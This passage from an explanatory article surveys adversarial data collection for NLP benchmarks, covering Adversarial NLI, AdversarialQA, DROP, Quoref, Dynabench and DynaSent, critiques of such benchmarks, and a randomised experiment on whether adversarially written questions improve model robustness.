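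Numerical tricks became much rarer in round 3, whichever figure one uses. The change of texts is a better explanation for this large drop than retraining, though Williams and colleagues suggest that the small drop in round 2 may have come from retraining the models to handle numbers. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and in the linguist's count, numbers mattered in 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to articles and 3.5% for fiction.

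One can check this using only the Wikipedia passages, which supplied all 2,000 development examples in rounds 1 and 2 and 200 in round 3. The published percentages imply that numbers mattered in about 80 of those 200, or 40%, the same share as in round 1. Retraining may well have made numerical errors rarer, as the stress test suggests. If so, other errors on Wikipedia passages became rarer at about the same rate.

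The share of examples that depend on staples such as negation, conjunctions, comparisons and word meanings rose from 31.4% in round 1 to 41.2% in round 2 and 50.2% in round 3. The first increase is harder to attribute to the texts, because rounds 1 and 2 both used Wikipedia. Reasoning from outside knowledge or plausibility was the most common category throughout, at around 60%.

### How current language models score

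When ANLI came out, large language models did poorly on it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, according to Nie and colleagues. After that, developers mostly stopped reporting NLI results. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found no other release paper for a large language model that included any. They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with up to 405 billion parameters, and none scored above 70% on round 3's development set. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some other NLI datasets.

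*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports the most recent scores, which cover eight language models and a re-run of the original RoBERTa. The table gives average accuracy over the three test sets.

| Model | ANLI |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, reasoning before it answers | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
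| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa (2020), trained on ANLI | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

Unlike RoBERTa, the language models in this study had no special training for the task. All of them except Grok had to answer in one word without reasoning first, and Grok's score covers only a subset of 400 examples. The eight don't include the strongest models of late 2026. These scores are therefore a poor guide to the best result now possible, but they show that the test still separates models that score similarly elsewhere, such as Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models, which all score about 89% on MNLI.

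Later rounds are still harder, even for models that weren't used to collect them. OLMo 3 32B scores 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3, after correction for its tendency to favour one answer. So the difficulty of rounds 2 and 3 can't come only from weaknesses specific to RoBERTa.

Shortcuts also help models less on ANLI than on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the test examples, which often makes them impossible for a person to answer. The models that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Researchers still use ANLI for other purposes too. For example, *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), a study of how to choose the examples that go into a prompt, uses round 3 as one of its test tasks.

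Any public test from 2020 may be in the training data of later models. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for sequences of 13 words from the test. They found text from 72% of the passages in round 1, 71% in round 2 and 34% in round 3, compared with 21% for MNLI. Such overlap is expected for passages from Wikipedia. They found only 1% to 4% of the hypotheses that were long enough to search for. The search covered the data for OLMo 2, the previous version, and would miss paraphrases. Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with two models they had trained themselves. Almost every ANLI example shared some text with the training data, but they saw no clear sign that this had raised the scores.

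Both searches looked at pretraining data, but a developer could also add ANLI's training set at a later stage of training. Outsiders can't check GPT-4o, Grok or the other models whose training data is secret. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the premises, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI, compared with 26% on MNLI. GPT-4o may have seen the test, know the facts from Wikipedia, or be using cues in the wording of the hypotheses.

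## How does the strength of the model in the loop change the data?

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues ran the same question-writing task three times and changed only the model that the writers tried to fool. Comparing the rounds of Adversarial NLI doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger model, because other things also changed between rounds.

The weakest of the three models was BiDAF, a 2016 neural network that, unlike BERT and RoBERTa, had no large-scale pretraining. All three were trained on SQuAD for extractive question answering, and the question writers also worked with SQuAD passages. A writer typed a question, highlighted the answer and tried again if the model's answer scored an F1 above 40%. The researchers kept only the questions that fooled the model, whereas ANLI's training set also includes failed attempts. They collected 12,000 questions against each model (10,000 for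 training and 1,000 each for validation and testing) and released the three sets as AdversarialQA.

### What the writers wrote

| | SQuAD (no model) | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | – | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that beat the model | – | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Longest run of words shared with the passage (average) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
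| Average answer length in words | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Questions that other people could answer | – | 87.95% | 85.41% | 82.63% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The writers' success rate fell as the models improved, but even RoBERTa lost 44% of the time.

Using BiDAF, the weakest model, cut the average overlap between question and passage from 3.0 words to 2.2, and the two stronger models cut it only a little further. The researchers also sorted 100 questions from each set by the kind of comprehension they require. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF. The interface may account for some of these changes, because its instructions advised writers to avoid the paragraph's words.

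As the models got stronger, more questions required outside knowledge or several steps of inference. For example, one passage names Tommy Lee Jones, Melanie Griffith, Sting and Sean Bean as the stars of a film, and a writer asked which musician appeared in it. Compared with SQuAD, all three sets have fewer questions that begin with "when" or "how", and fewer answers that are dates, names or numbers. These models are good at matching a question to a type of answer, so a "when" question about a passage with a single date is unlikely to fool them.

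The questions also became harder for people. Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other workers gave a matching answer, and they removed the rest from the validation and test sets. Even on the remaining questions, human F1 was about five points lower for the RoBERTa set than for the BiDAF set. But a BERT model trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions scored 26 points lower on the RoBERTa set (23.0, down from 49.3), although the writers of both sets were trying to fool other models. So most of the added difficulty is specific to models. It's unclear how much of the human decline comes from harder questions rather than bad ones, and the answerability check can't separate the two.

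### Retraining the same model

A model's mistakes depend partly on the random seed, which sets some of the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same SQuAD data with different seeds, then tested the retrained copies on the test questions that the original had answered incorrectly.

Average F1 rose from 5.5 to 21.3 for BiDAF, from 5.3 to 29.4 for BERT and from 5.9 to 26.7 for RoBERTa. The original scores are above zero because a wrong answer can still share words with the right one. The new copies answered between 12% and 19% of the questions exactly right, up from none for the original copies.

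These gains involve no new data, so they are a baseline for judging what the adversarial questions add. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD plus the questions written against it reached an F1 of 45.9 on the matching test set. That is 40 points above the copy that the writers attacked, but retraining with a new seed accounts for 21 of those points. About half of the apparent improvement therefore comes from how the test questions were selected, much as in the later rounds of ANLI.

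However, most of the difficulty carries over to new copies of the model. A retrained RoBERTa scores 86.3 on ordinary SQuAD questions but only 26.7 on those written to fool the original. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models as opponents at once, as the ANLI team did.

### Which questions teach which model

The researchers then trained each model on 10,000 questions from one source and tested it on questions from all the others. They took the ordinary questions from the same SQuAD passages that the adversarial writers had used, a control that ANLI lacked. But different people had written the SQuAD questions years earlier, and only the later randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues removed that difference.

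The tests also included two outside datasets, limited to questions that a model can answer by selecting words from a passage. DROP emphasises comparison and arithmetic. NaturalQuestions consists of real search queries, which nobody wrote to fool a model. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Trained on 10,000 questions from | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | DROP | Natural-Questions |
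|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| BERT | BiDAF set | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 69.8 |
| BERT | BERT set | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| BERT | RoBERTa set | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa | BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
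| RoBERTa | BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary questions scores 22.1 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Training on such questions raises the score to 41.0, and training on questions written to fool BiDAF, an older and much weaker model, raises it to 39.9. The BiDAF questions provide about 94% of the gain, and the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

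The BiDAF questions are the best training set in most of the table. BERT does best with them on every test except SQuAD, and RoBERTa on every test except SQuAD and the questions written to fool it. Surprisingly, a stronger model in the loop does not produce more instructive questions when there are only 10,000 to learn from.

Comparison questions may explain the DROP scores. These questions, such as which of two people won an election first, make up 60% of DROP. They make up 11% of the sampled questions written to fool BiDAF, 1% of those written to fool BERT and 3% of those written to fool RoBERTa. BiDAF is bad at comparisons, so the people trying to fool it wrote more of them, and models later trained on those questions got more practice. The samples are small, but this explanation fits the scores.

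Bartolo and colleagues also suggest that models overfit the RoBERTa questions, learning particular examples instead of something more general. Errors in the data may contribute too. Nobody checked whether individual training questions could be answered. If they resemble the test questions before filtering, about one in six in the RoBERTa set has an answer that three other people would fail to match, compared with one in eight in the BiDAF set.

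The ranking changes when the training data also includes the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions. RoBERTa then does best on all three adversarial tests when the added set is the one written against RoBERTa, scoring 70.6 on the BiDAF questions, 59.5 on the BERT questions and 45.9 on the RoBERTa questions. With the BiDAF set added instead, it scores 69.7, 57.3 and 42.4. My reading is that a model trained only on a small dataset has to learn the basic task from it as well as the hard cases, and questions written against a strong model are poor material for learning the basic task.

 

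Adding all of SQuAD to the training data also removes the damage to ordinary performance. RoBERTa scores 82.8 on SQuAD when trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but 72.1 when trained on 10,000 questions from the RoBERTa set. When trained on all of SQuAD, it scores about 86, with or without adversarial questions. *Models in the Loop* (2021) found a similar result in a smaller experiment that combined 2,000 SQuAD questions with 2,000 others.

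BiDAF itself learned almost nothing from these questions because it was too weak a model. After training on 10,000 questions that had fooled it, it scored 11.6 on the matching test, below the 15.7 it reached when trained on ordinary questions, and its score on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9.

Even with the best combination of training data, SQuAD plus all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 52.7 on the questions written against it, where people score 73.7. BERT did slightly better on those questions, at 54.2, while RoBERTa beat BERT on the questions written against BERT. This is one reason such sets are an unfair way to rank models.

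### Models as gatekeepers: DROP and Quoref

Two datasets from 2019 used a model in a more limited way. Their writers had to produce a particular kind of question, and a model in the background rejected the ones it could answer.

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) asked people for questions that require adding, subtracting, counting, sorting or comparing, and accepted only those that BiDAF answered wrongly. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. Asked for the difference, BiDAF answered "$16.3 million". BiDAF can only select words from the passage, so it can't give a sum or difference that the passage doesn't contain. About two-thirds of DROP's answers are numbers, so many questions were probably accepted because BiDAF couldn't produce the answer, however they were worded.

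*Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) contains over 24,000 questions about coreference, which means working out what "him" or "the bird" refers to elsewhere in a text. Writers could only submit questions that a BERT model trained on SQuAD got wrong, so by design that model would score about zero on the dataset. The same kind of model reached an F1 of 66.4 after training on Quoref, compared with 93.4 for people.

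Some of that improvement came from a new shortcut. The answer was the first or most frequently mentioned entity for 51% of the development questions that the retrained BERT answered correctly, compared with 12% of those it got wrong. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) later introduced a less biased set of questions, on which the best Quoref models did considerably worse. The model in the loop filters out questions that it can already answer by a shortcut, but not new shortcuts that a model could learn from the resulting data.

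### How long the questions stay useful

These datasets can soon become too easy to be useful as tests. In the study that introduced the questions written against BiDAF, RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 74.1 on them, close to the human score of 78.5. On DROP, the best existing system scored 32.7 in 2019, while people scored 96.4. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an F1 of 92.2 on DROP for a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

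Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measured this kind of ageing with a score for each question:

$$\text{AdvScore}=\frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

For each question, *μ* is a skilled person's estimated chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. *δ* is the disagreement among expert humans, which may indicate an ambiguous question, and *κ* measures how well the question separates strong from weak answerers. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a negative score means the models have the advantage. The Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* had the highest score with the models of 2020, then lost much of their lead over the next four years. The score of FM2, a set of adversarial fact-checking claims, has been negative since 2022.

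The questions seem to stay useful longer as training data, since those written to fool BiDAF still improved RoBERTa a great deal. But RoBERTa was the strongest model in the study, both to write against and to train, so the results don't show whether a much better model would gain anything. Better pretraining can also replace some of the benefit of more data. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) trained two models on SQuAD and AdversarialQA and found that the newer one, ELECTRA, did about as well as a RoBERTa trained with extra machine-written questions. AdversarialQA nevertheless remained in use for training and, according to *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022), was among the datasets used to train T0, a language model that learned many tasks from written instructions.

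Researchers also still use the questions for testing. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history and tested 13 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. On average, the models lost 11.0% of their score on the BiDAF questions, 12.7% on the BERT questions and 11.1% on the RoBERTa questions, compared with 3.9% on a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions. These are relative losses, so the same drop in points gives a larger percentage when the starting score is low. On this measure, at least, the strength of the model originally in the loop no longer makes a clear difference.

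According to the AdversarialQA website, the three sets are only the first round of a question-answering task on Dynabench, a platform for collecting data and testing models continuously.

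## Why replace fixed test sets with a platform that people keep attacking?

Researchers at Facebook and several universities, including the teams behind Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, built Dynabench. Nie and colleagues had already suggested that a benchmark, a dataset researchers share to compare models, could keep changing, with new rounds of attacks as models improve. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) present the platform as a way to run many such benchmarks. They argue that researchers no longer learn enough from static test sets, whose examples stay the same for every later model.

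### What goes wrong with a fixed test

The plainest problem with fixed test sets is saturation, when models score so high that a test can no longer separate them. In 2018 the designers of GLUE thought its nine language tasks were beyond the reach of existing methods, but models saturated it within a year. Its successor, SuperGLUE, had to leave out most of the tasks that researchers proposed for it in 2019 because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowd workers, as Bowman and Dahl (2021) recount in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* By 2021 models had also saturated the eight tasks that were included. DROP, a test from 2019, lasted longer, but by 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had come close to the human score.

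Annotation artifacts can raise scores without any such progress. The negations that predicted contradictions in SNLI in 2018 were still the top cues in a 2026 study.

A field can also overfit a test that it uses for years. Researchers keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes help little outside that test. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) warns that published results may come from tuning a model's settings on public test data. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) cites a more recent case, in which Meta fine-tuned Llama 4 specifically for conversational benchmarks.

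Test questions can also leak into training data, because developers now train on much of the public web. Searches in 2024 and 2026 both found text from much of Adversarial NLI in models' training data. The 2024 study found no clear sign that this had raised scores, so leakage is only a potential problem for this test.

Fresh examples prevent leakage, at least until someone publishes them, and developers can't tune a model to questions that don't exist yet. Saturation also comes later if people can still find errors in the newest model. But fresh examples don't prevent artifacts, because the people who write them still have writing habits, and Adversarial NLI contained new cues that earlier datasets did not.

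### From one attempt to the next round

Dynabench runs the same cycle as Adversarial NLI in a web browser. A visitor picks a task, such as sentiment analysis, and a label to aim for, then types a sentence meant to fool the model. The site shows the model's answer and offers a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to it. The writer can explain why the label is right and, separately, why the model went wrong, whereas Adversarial NLI invited writers to explain one or the other. Once other people have checked the examples, the research team in charge of the task can train a stronger model on them and put it on the site for the next round.

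A model's verified error rate depends on the examples people write to fool that particular model, whereas its accuracy on a static test depends on questions chosen in advance. Meta AI's September 2020 launch announcement, *Dynabench rethinking AI benchmarking*, calls the error rate a better indicator of a model's quality than static benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues add that worst-case performance matters more than average performance if a model will interact with people in a critical system.

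The platform opened with four tasks. Facebook AI (2021) credits each to a university team, and the Dynabench paper gives the early numbers.

| Task | Created at | Rounds | Examples | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | UNC Chapel Hill | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | University College London | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | Stanford | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
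| Hate speech detection | Alan Turing Institute, Sheffield, Simon Fraser | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues read these rates as clear evidence that the tasks are far from solved, but they warn against comparing tasks because the models and interfaces differ. The inference rate of 33.24% is hard to interpret even on its own, because it can't describe all four rounds and probably describes only the fourth. Adversarial NLI supplied about 169,000 of the 170,294 inference examples, and only 9.52% of its submissions were confirmed errors. Even if every newer example were a confirmed error, the overall rate would be only about 10%.

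### DynaSent, a dataset made on the platform

The sentiment data comes from *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020), which collected 121,634 sentences over two rounds. Five people labelled each sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

The first round of DynaSent used sentences from existing reviews. The team trained a RoBERTa model on reviews and used it to search eight million Yelp reviews for difficult sentences. Half of the sample were sentences that the model classified as positive although they came from one-star reviews, or negative although they came from five-star reviews. In 47% of all cases, the model's label differed from a clear human majority for positive, negative or neutral. The team then retrained the model and put it on Dynabench, where people trying to fool it wrote another 19,975 sentences, which make up only about a sixth of DynaSent.

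In small pilots, the team had people write sentences either from scratch or by editing a sentence from a real review. Those who wrote from scratch tended to repeat the same tricks. Many discovered that they could fool the model by reporting someone else's opinion and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong," and dozens of sentences follow that pattern. The edited sentences were longer, had a more varied vocabulary and looked more like the natural sentences of round one. The team therefore stopped asking for sentences written from scratch and excluded the ones it had from the development and test sets.

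Potts and colleagues report that writers fooled the model about 19% of the time. Dynabench's figure is 35%, for what appears to be the same 19,975 sentences. The difference probably comes from how each counts sentences with mixed sentiment. Writers often combined praise and complaint to fool the model, and a majority of the checkers labelled 3,334 training sentences as mixed, an answer the model couldn't give. Counting those as errors adds about 17 points, which is roughly the whole difference.

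The test sets contain only sentences on which at least four of the five checkers agreed. The attacked model scores exactly at chance on the selected sentences. The table shows the model's average F1 before and after retraining on the first round's data.

| Test set | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.7 | 73.1 |
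| Amazon reviews | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| DynaSent round 1 | 33.3 | 81.4 |
| DynaSent round 2 | 56.8 | 33.3 |

People score about 88 on the first round and 90 on the second, by a conservative estimate. The losses on Yelp and Amazon reviews may be related to how the older datasets count three-star reviews as neutral, although many of them mix praise and complaint. When the team had people relabel part of the film-review set, they labeled more of its "neutral" sentences positive, or negative, than neutral. But the retrained model was also trained on far fewer Yelp and Amazon reviews, which alone could lower its scores.

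The last row is surprising. The retrained model does far better than the old model on round 1 but scores 23 points below it on round 2. Writers had spent round 2 looking only for the new model's errors.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl share most of the complaints about static tests. They nevertheless argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. (They count Dynabench as a form of adversarial filtering, using the term more broadly than for programs that delete easy examples.)

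If a test consists entirely of one model's errors, a second model can top the ranking either by making fewer errors overall or by making just as many on different examples, because the test leaves out the examples that only the second model gets wrong. Researchers could even deliberately build a model that errs differently, for instance by pretraining it on text that the first model never saw.

Test sets built this way also underrepresent skills that models already have. If the attacked model handles simple negation, writers will submit few confirmed errors involving it, and a later model that has lost the skill will lose almost no points. A test of language understanding should include such skills because they are part of the task.

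Bowman and Dahl set four requirements for a benchmark. Good scores should mean that a model is reliably good at the task, in the kind of text the test covers. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. The test should detect any meaningful difference between models, and it should not reward harmful social biases. Adversarial collection helps most directly with detecting differences, because a harder test needs fewer examples to do so. A few thousand examples are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Making a test harder does not make its labels correct or unambiguous, and static tests often fail this requirement too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic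 word problems.

Some researchers would rather repair static tests than replace them. Experts could work alongside crowd workers, and the crowd workers could earn a bonus for avoiding overused words. More people could also check each label. By the researchers' optimistic estimate, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

The argument is convincing against ranking models on stored attacks, as the last row of the DynaSent table shows. It is much weaker when people write new attacks against each model, because then errors peculiar to one model count against it. Bowman and Dahl approve of occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to write valid examples that fool each of several systems. Dynabench's error rate could provide this comparison if the same people attacked every model under the same conditions. Their argument is also about tests, and an example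 that is useless for ranking two models may still be good training material.

### What the platform's designers reply

Kiela and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They worry that writers will focus too narrowly on one model's weakness and that newer models will lose abilities gained in earlier rounds, so they recommend testing on all earlier rounds and on good static tests, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. To make the data depend less on a single target, they suggest attacking several kinds of model at once, which they began doing in the fourth inference round. They admit they have no guarantee for future models, but they assume that a group of today's models is good enough for its errors to be informative about later ones.

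They also accept that adversarial data may be unnatural. Crowdsourced writing is already artificial, and asking people to fool a model can make it more so. To counter this, they suggest starting from real sentences, as in DynaSent, and mixing the adversarial data with ordinary data for both training and testing.

*Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP* says the difficulty of comparing results across rounds is probably the biggest obstacle to adoption. Its first answer is that researchers already live with this problem. The best-known machine translation contest uses new test data every year, and nobody compares a score from 2014 with one from 2016. Dynaboard, which Facebook added in 2021, provides a better answer. Researchers upload the model itself and not just its predictions, so the platform can run an old model on a new test set years later. This makes accuracy comparable, but not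 the verified error rate, because people would have to attack the old model again.

Besides accuracy, Dynaboard measures models' speed and memory use on identical hardware, and tests what Ma and colleagues call fairness and robustness by altering the inputs. For fairness, a program replaces "he" with "they" or "James" with "Jamal" and checks whether the model's answer changes. For robustness, it adds spelling mistakes and small paraphrases. A combined score, the Dynascore, uses estimates of how much accuracy users would give up for the other qualities. By default, accuracy carries half the weight and the other four share the rest, but users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

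These extra measures need careful reading. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) shows a question-answering leaderboard with ten systems. The system that ignores the question and always returns the whole passage has the highest fairness score, 95.97, but an F1 of 5.99. Ma and colleagues knew that their fairness measure was crude, but preferred it to having none.

The Dynabench paper does not directly answer the objection that scores depend on who attacks and how hard they try. Kiela and colleagues even expect expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowd workers do, and hope to attract them. The same model would then score worse against better attackers. Effort matters too. Many of DynaSent's writers used up their attempts without success and some misunderstood the goal, which lowered the error rate without making the model any stronger. Comparing error rates therefore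 requires knowing who the attackers were, what instructions they had and how many tries they got.

### After Facebook

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. Dynatask reduced this to writing a short configuration file that describes the inputs, outputs and scoring, from which the platform builds the web pages. Outside teams could propose a task, get approval and start collecting examples, provided they found and paid their own writers. By April 2022 the platform had 24 tasks, 559,229 examples and 5,595 crowd workers.

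Some of the new tasks had no adversaries. A translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used only the leaderboard and the service for running models. In an image-labelling task, participants uploaded training data to the platform, which trained models on it and scored them.

Facebook then handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its hardware benchmarks. MLCommons reported that the platform had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples at the time. It later put Dynabench in one working group with DataPerf, a series of contests on training data quality. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes one of these contests, which stayed close to the platform's original purpose. Participants looked for prompts that seem safe but make image generators produce unsafe pictures, and other people checked the results. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest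 to train language models on small amounts of text, used Dynabench only to receive models and publish scores, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

It is doubtful that anyone still attacks models on Dynabench. In January 2026, the MLCommons working group page *Data-centric ML* still described the group's benchmarks as powered by Dynabench and listed a sustainable funding model among its goals. The page is weak evidence of activity because its instructions for newcomers were to apply to the Medical Working Group, apparently text left over from another page. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and simulated agents, calls Dynabench the clearest precedent for benchmarks that update themselves, but cites it as an example to follow and not as a tool in use. The platform had an institutional home in 2026, but there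 is no good evidence that people collected new adversarial examples on it that year.

Other projects now do some of what Dynabench was built to do. On Arena, a website that ranks chatbots, visitors enter a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The prompts keep changing, as on Dynabench, but voters don't have to look for errors and nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct, so the votes measure preference. Developers can also adapt their models to the voters, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high Arena rank may partly reflect such adaptation. Google's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* announces a service on which outsiders build their own tests, much as they did with Dynatask.

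Hidden tests deal with leakage more directly. In DataPerf's version, participants submit programs, and the organisers run them on tasks the participants never see. The 2026 survey also recommends refreshing tests, but warns that scores on different versions may not be comparable. Kiela and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2021.

Kiela and colleagues hoped that adversarial datasets would last longer than ordinary ones, which would help justify their cost. Thrush and colleagues estimate that SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE each took about a year to saturate. Adversarial NLI has lasted much longer, at least for the models in the 2026 comparison, which left out that year's strongest models. This may be partly because few people were still trying to beat it.

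## Do models trained on this data become robust beyond the attacks they saw?

To tell whether trying to fool a model makes the data better, researchers need a comparison group that writes about the same texts without trying to fool a model. Adversarial NLI had no such group, and Beat the AI had only the older SQuAD questions for comparison. Kaushik and colleagues included one in a randomised experiment on question answering.

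### The randomised experiment

Of the 984 Mechanical Turk workers who took part, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a slightly more accurate model, and the third wrote questions without any model. All three groups wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They had nearly identical instructions and the same base pay, but the first two groups also earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. Both models had been trained on the same 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions (below, "the original data").

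Each group produced about 50,000 questions, from which the researchers built matched training sets. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, those two went into the first set. Two questions picked at random from the same five went into the second set, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and two random questions about the passage from the group without a model went into the third. The three sets therefore cover the same passages with the same number of questions on each, and each set has about 11,300 training questions. The researchers built three larger sets for ELECTRA in the same way, with about 14,600 questions each.

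The design separates two effects that other studies had combined. The second and third sets are both random samples of what people wrote, so a difference between them comes from writers trying to fool the model. The first and second sets come from the same writers, so a difference between them comes from keeping only the examples that fooled it.

The researchers then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set. This table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on the sets collected against BERT. The three middle columns are the AdversarialQA tests from Beat the AI. The last column averages the published scores on twelve datasets from other sources, including trivia, news, biomedical and textbook questions.

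| RoBERTa trained on | Written against RoBERTa | Written against BERT | Written against BiDAF | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| Random questions, same writers | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Standard questions | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| Original data only | 15.7 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| Original + questions that fooled BERT | 25.2 | 35.9 | 49.6 | 42.2 |
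| Original + random questions | 24.6 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 47.0 |
| Original + standard questions | 16.1 | 26.6 | 43.4 | 47.7 |

Models trained on the questions that fooled BERT scored 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points higher on the adversarial tests than models trained on standard questions. (The paper's text gives 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2, which are the gains when the original data is mixed in.) This is real generalisation, because the test questions came from different writers and were written to fool different models. Training on the random questions works about as well, so a question doesn't have to fool the model to be useful for this purpose.

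On the twelve other datasets, the order reverses. Models trained on standard questions outperform those trained on questions that fooled BERT on eleven of the twelve, and those trained on the random questions on nine. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. That fits the gains on adversarial tests, but success seems to matter more for the losses. RoBERTa's average score is 1.3 points lower with the random questions than with standard ones, and another 4.6 points lower with only the questions that fooled BERT.

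The big exception is DROP, where RoBERTa scores 24.4 after training on standard questions, 34.1 after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 38.1 after training on the random ones. DROP is arguably a fourth adversarial test, since its writers had to come up with questions that BiDAF got wrong. If DROP is excluded, training on questions written to fool BERT lowers RoBERTa's score by nearly three points.

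Training on adversarial questions lowered BERT's own scores more. On all twelve datasets, BERT scored higher after training on standard questions than after training on either kind of adversarial question. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1 after training on standard questions and 23.5 after training on questions that had fooled it. The questions collected against ELECTRA lowered scores less. RoBERTa averaged 45.6 after training on standard questions, 45.0 with a random sample of the adversarial questions, and 43.4 with only those that had fooled ELECTRA.

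### What the writers stopped asking

The questions that fooled BERT may be poor training material because they give a model less practice with questions people commonly ask. Each development set has 1,130 questions. In the standard set, 148 begin with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of questions written to fool BERT and 50 in the set of questions that did fool it. The counts for "who" are 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers asked about them less often, and keeping only the questions that fooled it removed many of those that remained.

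Writers instead asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning. In samples of 100, 7 of the standard questions needed it, compared with 18 of the random ones and 11 of the successes. This may explain part of the gain on DROP, but not all of it. The samples collected against ELECTRA show no such increase, yet RoBERTa still gained almost seven points on DROP after training on the random questions from that group.

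Bad questions may also have contributed. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong or vague answer is likely to count as fooling the model. One published example that fooled BERT, "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", asks two things at once and leaves unclear how much text the answer should include.

### What mixing changes

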